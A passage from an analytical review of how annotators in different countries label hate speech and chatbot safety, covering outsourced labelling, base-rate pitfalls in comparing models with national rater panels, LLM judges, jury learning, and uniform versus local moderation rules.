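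Ordinary slang could be as much of a problem as slurs. In *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), a Swahili researcher in Kenya mentions that Americans call a friend "dawg", which would be disrespectful in Kenya. A Kenyan labeller who hasn't heard much American music may mark this greeting as an insult, and the label would not show the client why.

### The Philippines

The Philippines hardly appears in these studies. Wang and colleagues interviewed the head of one labelling company there, but no annotators. They report that companies in the Philippines, Kenya and Nepal commonly prefer graduates. All 25 of their Indian annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, and one manager said that requiring a degree was a quick way to find people who could read English and use a computer.

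Even a complete set of labels from a firm in Manila would therefore come from an unusual group of Filipinos. The Filipinos in the eight-country survey by Jiang and colleagues were ordinary Facebook users, and those who worked on InstructGPT had passed OpenAI's screening test. Neither group shows how employees of an outsourcing firm respond to a rule that seems wrong to them.

### Swahili, Tamil and Maghrebi Arabic

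A worker who knows the language may still misunderstand a post. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 specialists in AI for Swahili, Tamil, Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic dialects of north-west Africa) and Quechua, recruited for their expertise and through other participants' recommendations. The interviewees were researchers, founders and platform employees rather than outsourced workers, so they describe labelling mostly from the client's side or from their own academic projects.

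One of them, who worked in industry, confirmed what the Kenyan moderators had told Elswah. Their company had given Kenyans posts to label in Swahili dialects they did not understand. It had tried to match posts with suitable people, but the language-recognition software performed badly on those dialects. The company therefore knew about the problem but couldn't reliably tell which posts it affected.

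North African posts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. About 100 million people speak Maghrebi dialects, according to the Internet Society Foundation's blog post *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). The blog post describes research that used focus groups, a survey of social media users, and interviews with moderators, company representatives and campaigners. The resulting report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital rights organisation, found that most American platforms apply the same policies everywhere. Elswah, who led the research, adds that moderators handle posts from across the Arab world, often in dialects they don't understand. An outside client may overlook the difference in dialect between a Moroccan post and an Egyptian moderator because it classes both as "Arabic".

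Even native Tamil speakers can miss some abuse in their language. A researcher told Shahid and colleagues that some people use "shuttlecock" as an abusive word for Muslim women who wear a burka. The researcher also said that companies that hire gig workers, who are usually men, would get the label "harmless" for comments such as "you are my sweetheart". Women on the researcher's own team who had experienced harassment recognised the comment as part of a familiar pattern.

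The sweetheart comment shows how loose a description "Indian raters" is. Hiring Tamil speakers would solve the problem with "shuttlecock" only if they knew the slur, and it wouldn't help with "sweetheart" if they were all men. Shahid and colleagues also cite research on moderation during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which found that moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced which posts counted as ethnic hate speech. Moderators from minorities were often at the bottom of the hierarchy and had little say. Outsourced labelling can therefore favour one side of a local conflict without the client noticing.

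Sometimes the rule itself doesn't suit the way people speak locally. A Kenyan researcher noticed that people spread ethnic hatred through superlatives about their own group and talk of "us" and "them", often without a slur, so his team wrote a guideline to cover this. Because Twitter had left such posts up, he concluded that it defined hate speech differently. He may be right, but Twitter may instead have had a suitable rule and nobody to apply it in Swahili.

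Local speech also changes faster than guidelines do. During Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis, people incited violence with the word "madoadoa", which means "spots". In the 2022 election they used "sipangwi", roughly "nobody tells me what to do", the title of a popular song. A list of banned words from the earlier election would not have included it, and a labeller in another country would have had no reason to suspect it.

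These studies amount to one programme of research, so they support one another less than independent studies would. Elswah wrote the Swahili report, led the Maghrebi research and co-wrote the paper with Shahid. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) later compared its findings on the same four languages. The results may agree partly because the researchers asked similar questions each time.

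### The missing comparison of labels

Interviews can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but not how often it changes a label. Suppose a moderator handles 1,000 posts a day and misunderstands a Tanzanian phrase in one of them. The error rate is only 0.1%, but the moderator has a new example to tell an interviewer every day. If the moderator made this kind of mistake in 100 posts a day, the error rate would be 10%, and the interview might sound much the same.

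The people who agree to talk may also be unusual. Some were in dispute with their employers. Others had signed agreements not to discuss the work, and these agreements probably kept more contented colleagues silent too, so the accounts could exaggerate the problem. They could also understate it, because raters can't report misreadings they never noticed, such as when a Kenyan rater takes an American insult for a compliment and remembers the post as easy.

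None of these studies compares outsourced workers' labels with the labels that the guideline's writers gave the same items. The nearest comparison is in DICES-350, where safety experts rated as unsafe many chatbot replies that most ordinary raters had rated safe. All those raters lived in the United States. Guideline writers and raters can evidently disagree a good deal even when they live in the same country, so a study of Kenyan workers would need an American comparison group.

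A useful study would need labels from several groups on the same sample of ordinary and difficult comments.

| Who labels | What their labels would show |
|---|---|
| Several of the guideline's authors, working separately | How far the authors agree with one another |
| Workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines, at their normal pace | How often the client gets a label its own staff wouldn't have chosen |
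| Some of those workers without a time target | How much of the difference comes from haste |
| Workers in the client's country, with the same training and targets | How much comes from the job rather than the country |

The researchers would need both the workers' first answers, before a quality analyst corrected them, and the labels the firm delivered. They should also ask the workers beforehand for their own opinion of each comment, and let them mark comments they don't understand. Otherwise the researchers couldn't distinguish between a missed slur, a rushed guess and a real difference in values.

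Suppose two of the guideline's authors disagree on 10% of comments, and a worker and an author disagree on 15%. By the standard sample-size formula, the study would need about 700 comments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates Sama gave for the OpenAI project, one worker would label them in ten shifts, and the client would pay $1,125. Thirty workers in one country would cost about $34,000. The study would need that many workers because a difference based on three or four could just reflect those individuals rather than their country.

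Some clients already have part of the data. One practitioner whom Wang and colleagues interviewed worked for a company that regularly used check items, so it had its own answers and the workers' answers to the same questions. Comparing these answers by country would take very little extra work. But if the company chose check items with obvious answers, it would find less disagreement than there is on comments that people argue about.

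## Whose judgements trained models reproduce

Outsiders rarely see the labels that an outsourcing firm delivers, but they can often test the systems that companies train on such labels. Researchers run a model on comments that raters in several countries have already judged and see which country's labels it matches best. The results so far conflict, partly because a model can match a country's labels for reasons unrelated to the values of people there.

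### How a strict model matches a strict country

A model that flags many comments as offensive will tend to match the labels of countries whose raters flag many, even if the model and the raters flag different comments. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose raters in country A flag 50 of 100 comments, and raters in country B flag 20. A program that flags 80 comments at random will, on average, match A's labels on 50 comments and B's on only 32, so it will seem to share A's judgement.

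Correlation is a fairer measure than the share of matching labels because it depends less on overall strictness. It measures whether the model gives higher scores to the comments that raters flag. But when the raters' labels are yes or no, their strictness still limits how high the correlation can be. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, their correlation with such labels can't exceed about 0.80 when raters flag half the comments, or about 0.58 when they flag a tenth. Correlations therefore tend to be lower for lenient countries. They also tend to be lower for countries with small or badly split panels, because those panels' labels are noisy.

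### Two tests of Perspective

Perspective API is a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, which also released the comments used in D3CODE. Davani and colleagues compared its scores with the majority label from raters in each of the dataset's eight regions. The correlation was highest for Latin America and Arab Culture and lowest for the Sinosphere and Oceania.

Those are also the two strictest regions and the two most lenient, which is what the base-rate problem would produce. Davani and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that Perspective's average score was fairly high (0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1). Noise may have contributed in the Sinosphere, where raters agreed with one another least. But it can't explain why Perspective matched North Americans less well than Latin Americans, since North Americans agreed with one another slightly more.

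Perspective's scores also agreed more with the ratings of people who scored high on care. But those people gave higher offensiveness ratings in general, so this may be the same effect.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) got nearly the opposite result for Latin America. They asked 484 unpaid volunteers on a website for experiments to judge 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset whose annotators were mostly British. The volunteers could see how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's. The researchers grouped the volunteers by where they had lived longest and correlated each group's average judgements with Dynahate's labels and several models' outputs.

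| Group | Ratings | Dynahate's labels | Perspective | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| African and Islamic countries | 234 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| "Confucian" (East Asian) countries | 154 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

If Latin American volunteers each rated as many posts as the others did, only about six took part. With 65 ratings, the plausible range for their correlation with Perspective is about −0.15 to 0.34, which includes the English-speaking group's 0.33. The two studies may not conflict about Latin America, because this one has too little data from there to support a conclusion.

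Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, educated, White and young people. Part of that pattern comes from the number of ratings. The English-speaking group's score for each post averages about 13 people's answers, while most of the smaller groups' scores rest on one or two. Based on how much English speakers agree with each other, we estimate that with one rater per post, their scores would correlate at about 0.47 with Dynahate's labels, 0.22 with Perspective and 0.27 with GPT-4. After this correction, Dynahate's labels matched the East Asian group as well as the English-speaking one, and GPT-4 matched the East Asian group better. The correction is rough, and the East Asian ratings probably came from only about 15 people, but it leaves little evidence that datasets and models generally align better with Western raters on this task.

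### Language models and CREHate's five countries

CREHate avoids unequal groups because each country supplied five votes per post. Lee and colleagues asked five language models whether each post was hateful and counted how often the answers matched each country's majority label.

| Model | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
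| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Orca 2 | 69.1% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| OPT | 69.3% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 64.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models tend to be more accurate on labels from Australia, Britain and the United States. This holds on average, but not for every model. GPT-4 did equally well on Australian and South African labels, GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels better than American ones, and Flan-T5 matched American labels worst of all. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to how current ones behave.

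The clearest result is that GPT-4 matched American labels six percentage points more often than Singaporean ones. But people in other countries also had trouble matching Singapore's labels. GPT-4 matched them slightly more often than the South African panel did (74.0% of posts), and less often than the British panel did (about 77%).

Lee and colleagues checked whether divided panels caused the gap by looking only at posts on which all five of a country's raters had agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the unanimous American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. This is good evidence that divided panels don't fully explain the gap. It's weaker evidence that the gap reflects something about Singapore itself, because the unanimous posts were different in each country and Singapore's raters came from a separate platform.

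### GPT-4o and the relabelled chatbot replies

Ajayi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same guideline as their Nigerian and Indian volunteers, then compared its labels with the volunteers' labels and with the original ones. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model finds more of the unsafe replies and flags fewer safe ones, averaged over the safe and unsafe labels. GPT-4o scored highest against the original labels, and the researchers concluded that it aligns mostly with Western culture.

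The base-rate problem accounts for some of this. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o labelled about half the replies unsafe, close to the original 46%. The Nigerian majority labelled about 76% unsafe and the Indian majority about 83%. The table adds the F1 expected from tossing a coin for each reply, and the phi coefficient, the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels.

| Labels | F1, GPT-4o | F1, coin tosses | Phi, GPT-4o |
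|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Nigerian majority | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Indian majority | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Predictions made by coin toss also appear to align with the original labels. On the phi coefficient, the original and Nigerian labels score almost the same, though the Indian labels still score lower.

The same figures imply that the Nigerian and Indian majorities each agreed with about 95% of GPT-4o's "unsafe" labels, while only about two-thirds of those labels matched the original ones. GPT-4o therefore rarely flagged a reply that the volunteers accepted, and the gap arose because the volunteers flagged many replies that GPT-4o didn't. A developer could narrow it by making GPT-4o stricter, although this wouldn't show which extra replies to flag.

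Classifiers also produced about half of the original labels, so GPT-4o's agreement with "Western culture" is partly agreement with other programs.

### American-built and Indian-built models

Comparing averages can also misidentify the country whose judgements a model reproduces. Phutane and Vashistha asked four American-built models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) and four Indian-built ones to score the comments that disabled people in the two countries had rated for ableism.

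| Who scored | 85 ableist comments, average | Comment about attending a charity event | Comment about being too young for medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| Disabled people in the United States | 6.47 | 5.78 | 7.04 |
| American-built models | 8.56 | 6.18 | 6.75 |
| Indian-built models | 6.10 | – | – |

On average, the American-built models' ratings were closer to those of the Indian participants, because the models and the Indians were both stricter than the Americans. But on the two individual comments, the models' scores were almost the same as the Americans' and more than twice as high as the Indians'. Claude and GPT-4o described the charity comment as "inspiration porn", a term from the disability movement for praise that uses disabled people to make others feel good.

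Two hand-picked comments are weak evidence, and correlating the models' scores with each country's across all 85 comments would give stronger evidence. Still, the explanations support the scores, because the models gave a reason that American participants also gave and Indian participants seldom did.

The Indian-built models didn't reliably reproduce Indian judgements either. Their output often got a comment's meaning wrong or described a harm that wasn't there. Two of them produced arguments that autism or depression isn't a disability, a claim Indian participants strongly rejected.

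### Telling the model which country to judge for

A model that has learned how people in different countries judge posts should be able to adjust its answers when a country is named. Lee and colleagues named the country when they asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful, for example "in Singapore". Naming Singapore slightly lowered its accuracy on Singaporean labels, from 74.7% to 73.3%, and naming South Africa didn't improve its match with South African labels.

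Most of Phutane and Vashistha's models also gave similar scores when the prompt mentioned India. The exception was Nanda, an Indian-built model, whose average ableism score fell from 7.04 to 6.71. The average should have risen, though a fall would have been right for compliments.

These were short prompts. A description of local slurs and norms might have worked better, and newer models may respond differently.

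### Raters, training text, guidelines and items

Davani and colleagues suggest that Perspective matched Latin American, Arab and Sub-Saharan African raters because developers recruit many crowdworkers from the Global South. This could be true, but the match doesn't show who labelled Perspective's training data. In a different dataset, Founta and colleagues' tweets, Venezuelans made up nearly half of the rater pool, and a classifier trained on those labels might well pick up their standards.

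Jigsaw's own labels should show the raters' influence more directly than Perspective does. They correlated only weakly with D3CODE's labels. Davani and colleagues single out Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe, but Western Europe doesn't fit the explanation. The weak correlations are also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately picked many comments with Jigsaw scores near the middle, which left little variation to correlate.

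For language models, the training text is a strong rival explanation, because they are trained on an enormous amount of it before any rater judges their replies. Three of the four Indian-built models in the ableism study are versions of Meta's Llama with further training, and Nanda's scores stayed close to Llama's, so building a model in India evidently doesn't replace what it learned earlier.

Language had a large effect too. The American-built models gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity score of 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi. They were generally more lenient in Hindi, unlike the Indian participants. The same raters had influenced each model in both languages, so the raters' nationality can't by itself explain the difference. The models may have learned less about insults in Hindi.

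Shared guidelines can also make a model's labels match people's. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual people labelled a sample of 3,000 model replies, and GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs fairly well (kappa was 0.64). But the people worked from guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, with the same kinds of definitions and examples. The result shows that GPT-4o and South Asian raters can apply one set of instructions similarly, but not that they would agree without shared instructions.

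The choice of posts also affects how well a model appears to match a country's raters. GPT-4 matched South African labels on 80.6% of CREHate's posts from the older, mostly American collection, but on only 73.8% of the posts gathered in the other four countries. A test that used only the older posts would have overstated how well GPT-4 reproduces South African judgement.

Correlations cannot separate these causes, because a model's raters, text, guideline and items usually change together. Researchers could separate them with an experiment. They could train five copies of one model on the same CREHate posts, each with a different country's labels, and test them all on posts held back from training. Since everything else would be identical, differences between the copies would come from the labels. They would also need copies trained on labels from randomly mixed panels, to see how much difference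 chance makes. CREHate's 1,580 posts may be too few for a precise answer, but the design would work with a larger collection.

### Models in place of raters

Developers increasingly ask a language model to label text, and use its labels to train other models, test them, or check replies before users see them. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) tested whether a model is a reasonable substitute for human raters, using the 350 DICES conversations and 112 American raters. GPT-4 predicted the group's view better than a typical individual did, but worse than a small panel. Its yes-or-no labels correlated at 0.59 with the raters' average, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters.

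The study compared ten groups defined by race and gender, not by country. GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others, but those differences could have been due to chance, and the data were too limited to show whether any were real. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, it did no better than guessing.

In 27 conversations, GPT-4 accepted a reply that most raters called unsafe, and 17 of those replies were harmless-looking advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. In another 21, GPT-4 objected and most raters didn't, usually because the chatbot had expressed a stereotype or had failed to condemn a hateful remark. Ajayi and colleagues' Nigerian and Indian volunteers also objected to chatbots that let such remarks pass, so on this point GPT-4 was closer to them than to the American majority. That is hard to reconcile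 with the simple claim that Western models reproduce Western judgements.

Replacing a large pool of raters with one model is also like giving all the work to one rater, because the model's peculiarities don't cancel out as those of many people would.

The choice of model can matter a great deal. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same chatbot replies. Some replies concerned violence and other obvious harms, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people.

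| Question about the English replies | Percentage agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? (violence and similar) | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it safe? (advice and decisions) | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? (violence and similar) | 54% | 0.03 |

On advice and decisions, the models agreed no more than would be expected by chance. The 74% agreement looks high only because most of them called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The original DIASAFETY labels differed greatly from the Nigerian and Indian ones on the same question. Switching from one of these models to another could change a developer's labels about as much as hiring raters on another continent.

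The study had no human labels, so it can't show which model was right. The six models were mostly small or cheap ones from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might agree more with each other.

In other tests, models matched people well on some tasks and less well on others. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, GPT-4o's ratings of how severe a harm was agreed with the majority of human annotators 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that models agreed with human raters only 62% to 71% of the time, and that every model fell below 60% on self-harm. Agreement probably differed because sorting harms into broad levels is easier than choosing between two similar replies. Bavaresco (2025) also found that results varied by task, and recommends checking a model against human labels for the specific task before relying on it. For a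 product with users in many countries, that check would need human labels from more than one of them.

Model judgements can also enter the human labels. One native English speaker labelled all 2,123 conversations with AI companions in *AICompanionBench* (2026). Those labels agreed only moderately with the combined verdict of six language models (kappa 0.59). The annotator then reviewed the labels while able to see the models' answers, and the test uses the revised labels as its correct answers. Some revisions surely fixed mistakes, but a model that scores well may partly be agreeing with other models, and users of the dataset can't tell which labels the annotator would have chosen alone.

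## Uniform rules, local rules or recorded disagreement

Even with accurate labels from five countries, a client would still have to decide whose judgement should count when the labels conflicted. It could write one rule and train raters everywhere to apply it, write separate rules and hire raters for each place, or keep every group's labels and decide later how to weigh them. All three policies have serious defenders, and all three have problems when most people in a country despise the group that a comment is about.

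### One rule for every country

American platforms mostly use one set of rules for all countries, apart from temporary changes during elections and crises. Company representatives told the Center for Democracy & Technology that a single set of policies is easier to apply than dozens when there are millions or billions of posts a year. They also said that a single set treats users equally, since two people who post about the same news event should get the same decision wherever they live. A single policy can also help a company resist a government that wants a different one.

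The best argument for a single rule is that it can protect people whose neighbours dislike them. If a platform forbids calling a religious group vermin, the ban applies even in countries where most people would approve of the insult, and no local vote can change that.

Users under the same written rule have had different experiences. The Center surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, who mostly used large American platforms. About 58% of the Tamil users said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 22% of the Swahili users. The gap is too large to be chance, but it could have several causes. Tamil users may post more about contested politics, or the software may process Tamil badly. People may also remember unfair removals better than fair ones.

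The main objection to uniform rules is that a "global" rule reflects the norms of a particular place. Shahid and Vashistha (2023), in *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, interviewed 19 Bangladeshis whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its community standards. Many felt that the company was judging them by Western norms, and one asked, "How would you set a standard for the world?" The table gives five of the incidents they described. The judgements in its last column are not findings of the study.

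| What users posted | Facebook's reason for acting | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of village children swimming naked | Child nudity | A different rule |
| Requests for blood donors, with phone numbers | Breach of privacy | An exception for contact details people share themselves |
| Historic pictures of atrocities in Bangladesh's war of liberation | Violence | An exception for historical records |
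| A joke about burning effigies of the semester after exams | Inciting violence | A better reading of the same rule |
| A reply objecting to "Malaun", a slur for Bengali Hindus | Hate speech | A better reading of the same rule |

Someone who favours a single rule can answer most of these complaints without abandoning the rule. The last two decisions look like mistakes that a reader who knew Bengali and had time to think would probably have avoided. The two exceptions would suit users in every country, not only Bangladesh. Only the swimming photographs require a choice between norms, and Facebook might still have a good reason to remove them, because strangers can copy a picture and use it in ways the photographer never imagined.

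The interviews can't show how often a single rule goes wrong. Facebook had restricted all 19 participants, 18 of them were men, and all had university degrees. Shahid and Vashistha cite research in which Western users also complained that moderators lacked common sense, so some of these grievances may have little to do with Bangladesh.

### Rules and raters for each place

Researchers who write local rules usually begin by consulting the people the rules are about. Shahid and colleagues describe teams that asked linguists, activists and members of targeted communities to help write a guideline before anyone labelled a post. TikTok also adapts its policies on cultural matters to particular regions.

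Raters with local knowledge can recognise that a post is harmful even when it contains no recognisable insult. In South Asia, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026), a post that is neither sexual nor violent can endanger a woman if it breaches a code of honour. A rater in Manila might see nothing wrong with a stranger's photograph of a woman at a party, but a rater in Lahore might realise that her family could attack her for it.

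Local knowledge can also show that an apparent insult is harmless. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that Perspective treats "fat" as an insult, but that people in Africa consider fatness beautiful and a sign of wealth. Because this claim covers a whole continent, it also shows how hard it is to define "local".

The average benefit of hiring locally may be modest. In CREHate, randomly mixed panels disagreed with each other almost as often as panels from different countries did, so most label changes would happen with any new panel of five, local or not. The benefit should be greater for local slurs and codes of honour, but the interviews don't compare decisions under local and global rules, so they can't show how much greater.

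Local raters may also enforce the norms that put people at risk. Knowing the code of honour can help a rater see the danger in the stranger's photograph, but a rater who believes in the code may find the woman's own photograph offensive. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that TikTok's approach sometimes hinders users who challenge local norms that violate their rights. Shahid and Vashistha add that platforms often recruit local moderators from existing power hierarchies and government agencies.

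A company can, however, hire people for their knowledge without letting them set the rules. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns each post to a moderator who is a native speaker of its language. The Center reports that the platform's users were largely satisfied, but doubts that this would work on a much larger scale. The case for local raters is stronger than the case for local rules, because an American platform could assign posts in the same way and still apply one policy.

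### Choosing a jury after the labels are in

Both policies require the client to decide before labelling starts whose judgement counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to postpone that choice and make it visible. It uses a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The method has four steps.

1. Train a program to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet. It works like a film recommendation system, combining the text with what it has learned about the person and about the groups they belong to.
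2. Choose a jury by giving each of its 12 seats a description, such as "woman" or "Black conservative".
3. Fill the seats at random with people from the dataset who fit, predict each person's rating, and average the 12 predictions.
4. Repeat this with many juries of the same make-up, and use the median of their averages as the verdict.

Suppose the program predicts that raters in country A would give the comment "Typical. You people couldn't organise a queue." an average of 1.4, and raters in country B an average of 0.7. A jury with six seats for each country averages (6 × 1.4 + 6 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.05. If the client counts anything above 1 as toxic, the comment is toxic under this jury. Moving one seat from A to B lowers the average to 0.99, and the comment stays up. Gordon and colleagues built a search for the smallest change to a jury that reverses the result, so a client can see how much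 the result depends on the mix of raters.

The seats can also depend on the comment's topic. A client might reserve some for women when the topic is women's rights, or for the relevant religious groups when it is religion.

The program predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version given only people's groups had an error of 0.81. Group information therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits the earlier finding that country does little to predict any one rater's answers. The gain was largest for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

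Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the make-up of juries, and could analyse 16 of the results. About 74% of the original raters were White. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries as in the original pool, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments.

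That 14% may overstate how much the choice of jurors changed the verdicts, and it doesn't show whether the changed verdicts were better. The moderators' juries used the new program and the comparison used the old one, so some verdicts may have changed because the new program predicts differently. A fairer comparison would run the new program twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that matched the original pool.

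Somebody still has to choose the jury, and a government could use the same software to seat 12 of its supporters. Gordon and colleagues reply that majority voting already produces a jury, whose make-up depends on who happened to sign up for the work. Their method at least records the choice and lets other people test a different one. Their reply is a good answer to the risk of careless clients but doesn't address malicious ones, and they claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

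The jury experiment's dataset recorded race, gender, politics and several other characteristics, but not country, so the experiment doesn't show how well a jury of Kenyans and Canadians would work. D3CODE would allow a first test because it records each rater's country. It also has 35 ratings from most raters, compared with only about 20 from most raters in the jury experiment.

### Predicting one person's judgement

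If a program can predict individual ratings, a company could drop the jury and give each user their own standard. Li and colleagues tested how well current models can do this by giving a model 100 of one American rater's harmfulness scores and asking it to predict that person's other 50.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No scores | 26.3 |
| Average scores from all raters | 25.4 |
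| A written summary of one person's values | 23.3 |
| That person's own 100 scores | 19.6 |

Personal scores reduced the error by about 23% compared with average scores. GPT-5 had an error of 19.5, no better than GPT-4.1. Both models were still wrong by about a fifth of the scale after seeing 100 examples, which is far more than most users would agree to provide.

It isn't clear whether the models learned from the examples which harms a person takes seriously, or only that the person gives high scores. The second explanation would fit the poorer result for written summaries, since a description of someone's values may not show how they use a scale. Li and colleagues could check by giving the model only each person's average score. If the error fell almost as far as it did with the examples, most of the gain would come from general strictness and response style.

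Even perfect predictions of people's judgements would be much more useful for some decisions than others. A personal filter can hide the bus comment from a reader who dislikes it. But if the comment is about that reader, everyone else in the neighbourhood can still see it, and some may act on it. A platform has to make one decision about whether the comment stays up, so it needs a way to combine people's judgements as well as predict them.

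### The price of separate panels

Recording disagreement between countries takes more labels. With five raters per post in each of five countries, CREHate's 1,580 posts needed 39,500 labels, compared with 7,900 for five raters per post from a single pool.

Raters in the study by Davani and colleagues took a median of 13 minutes to label 40 comments, or about 20 seconds each. At the $15 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, each label would cost about 8 cents. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for roughly 50 images, or 45 cents each, but their raters had to answer several questions about every image.

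| Design for 1,580 posts | Labels | Cost at 8 cents | Cost at 45 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of five | 7,900 | about $640 | about $3,600 |
| Five raters in each of 5 countries | 39,500 | about $3,200 | about $17,800 |
| Five raters in each of D3CODE's 21 countries | 165,900 | about $13,500 | about $74,700 |

These figures exclude platform fees, rejected work, translation, training and the cost of writing local guidelines. For the 107,620 comments in the jury experiment, five national panels would cost about $219,000 at the lower price, compared with $44,000 for one pool. The difference would be negligible for a large AI company, but researchers working on Quechua could afford neither option. They told Shahid and colleagues that they rely on volunteers and need months to label anything.

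A client could spend less by hiring one rater from each of the five countries for every post and recording each rater's country. This takes the same 7,900 labels as an ordinary pool and gives 1,580 votes per country, enough to show whether one country is stricter overall but not to give each country a reliable label for each post. To get those labels, the client could complete the national panels only for posts on which the first five raters split. If they split on 60% of posts, the total would be 26,860 labels, about a third fewer than the full design.

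A jury program could reduce the number further by predicting the missing votes, but the client would have to check those predictions against real votes from every country it planned to include in the jury.

### Contempt for a group, and any mention of it

Suppose a platform operates in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality. One user writes of a gay couple, "People like that shame the whole village." Another writes, "My brother and his husband are coming on Sunday." Most local raters find the first comment inoffensive and the second offensive.

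A pool of local raters would keep the insult and remove the family news. A single rule for all countries could remove the insult and keep the family news if it banned contempt for people's sexual orientation but allowed other mentions of it. Such a rule protects people only through what it bans. If the people who wrote it had shared the local majority's view, it would have spread that view to every other country.

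With a jury, the result depends on how many seats each group gets. Suppose gay raters score the insult 3 and the family news 0, while everyone else scores them 0.5 and 2. As before, an average above 1 means removal.

| Seats for gay raters, out of 12 | Average for the insult | Average for the family news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, stays | 2.00, removed |
| 3 | 1.13, removed | 1.50, removed |
| 4 | 1.33, removed | 1.33, removed |
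| 6 | 1.75, removed | 1.00, stays |

Reserving three seats for gay raters is enough to get the insult removed, but the family news stays up only if they hold six. When the threshold is low, a few raters who feel strongly can get a comment removed, and so can many who feel mild distaste. A client that reserved four seats to protect gay raters would therefore also remove their ordinary conversation.

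In such a country, the client might be unable to fill even four seats. Davani and colleagues did not ask D3CODE's raters about sexual orientation because the information is sensitive. They also set no quota for non-binary people, since collecting that information is unsafe in many countries. A jury can include only people who can safely say which groups they belong to, so it becomes less useful as the danger to a minority grows.

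Someone who starts from human rights would say that neither comment should go to a vote. A person is entitled to mention his family and to live without organised hatred, whatever local people think. On this view, local raters can help a company recognise an insult, but they have no authority to make it acceptable. Human rights give clearer guidance on the family news than on the insult, because freedom of expression also covers a good deal of rudeness. The United Nations definition of hate speech also does not name sexual orientation, so raters who use the definition have to decide whether sexual orientation is an "other identity factor".

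Pluralists begin from the fact that people disagree. Rastogi and colleagues describe human values as diverse and often conflicting, and want AI systems that can adjust to different viewpoints. A pluralist can ask who chose the list of rights and who interprets it. A pluralist also doesn't have to side with a national majority, because gay people in a country are as much a part of it as their neighbours.

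But the pluralist has to decide whether contempt for gay people is a viewpoint that deserves representation. If it is, a large enough majority can always outvote gay people. If it isn't, the pluralist has accepted a rule that no vote can overturn, which is what the human-rights side wanted. The human-rights position therefore seems better for these two comments. It helps much less with the bus comment, where no obvious right is at stake and people differ about manners, so recorded disagreement is more useful there.

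Davani and colleagues deny that a group's sensitivity is enough to decide policy, and they also decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's. These positions are compatible if a label is only a report of what someone finds offensive, because a platform can have good reason not to act on an accurate report.

Existing ratings don't show how common the problem is. In one D3CODE comment, the writer lists transgender athletes and students, blames feminism for them, and says they were unheard of 20 years ago. Most raters in Arab Culture, Latin America, North America and Oceania found the comment offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. As with the comment about adultery and same-sex marriage, a single score doesn't show whether a rater disliked the writer's contempt or the subject.

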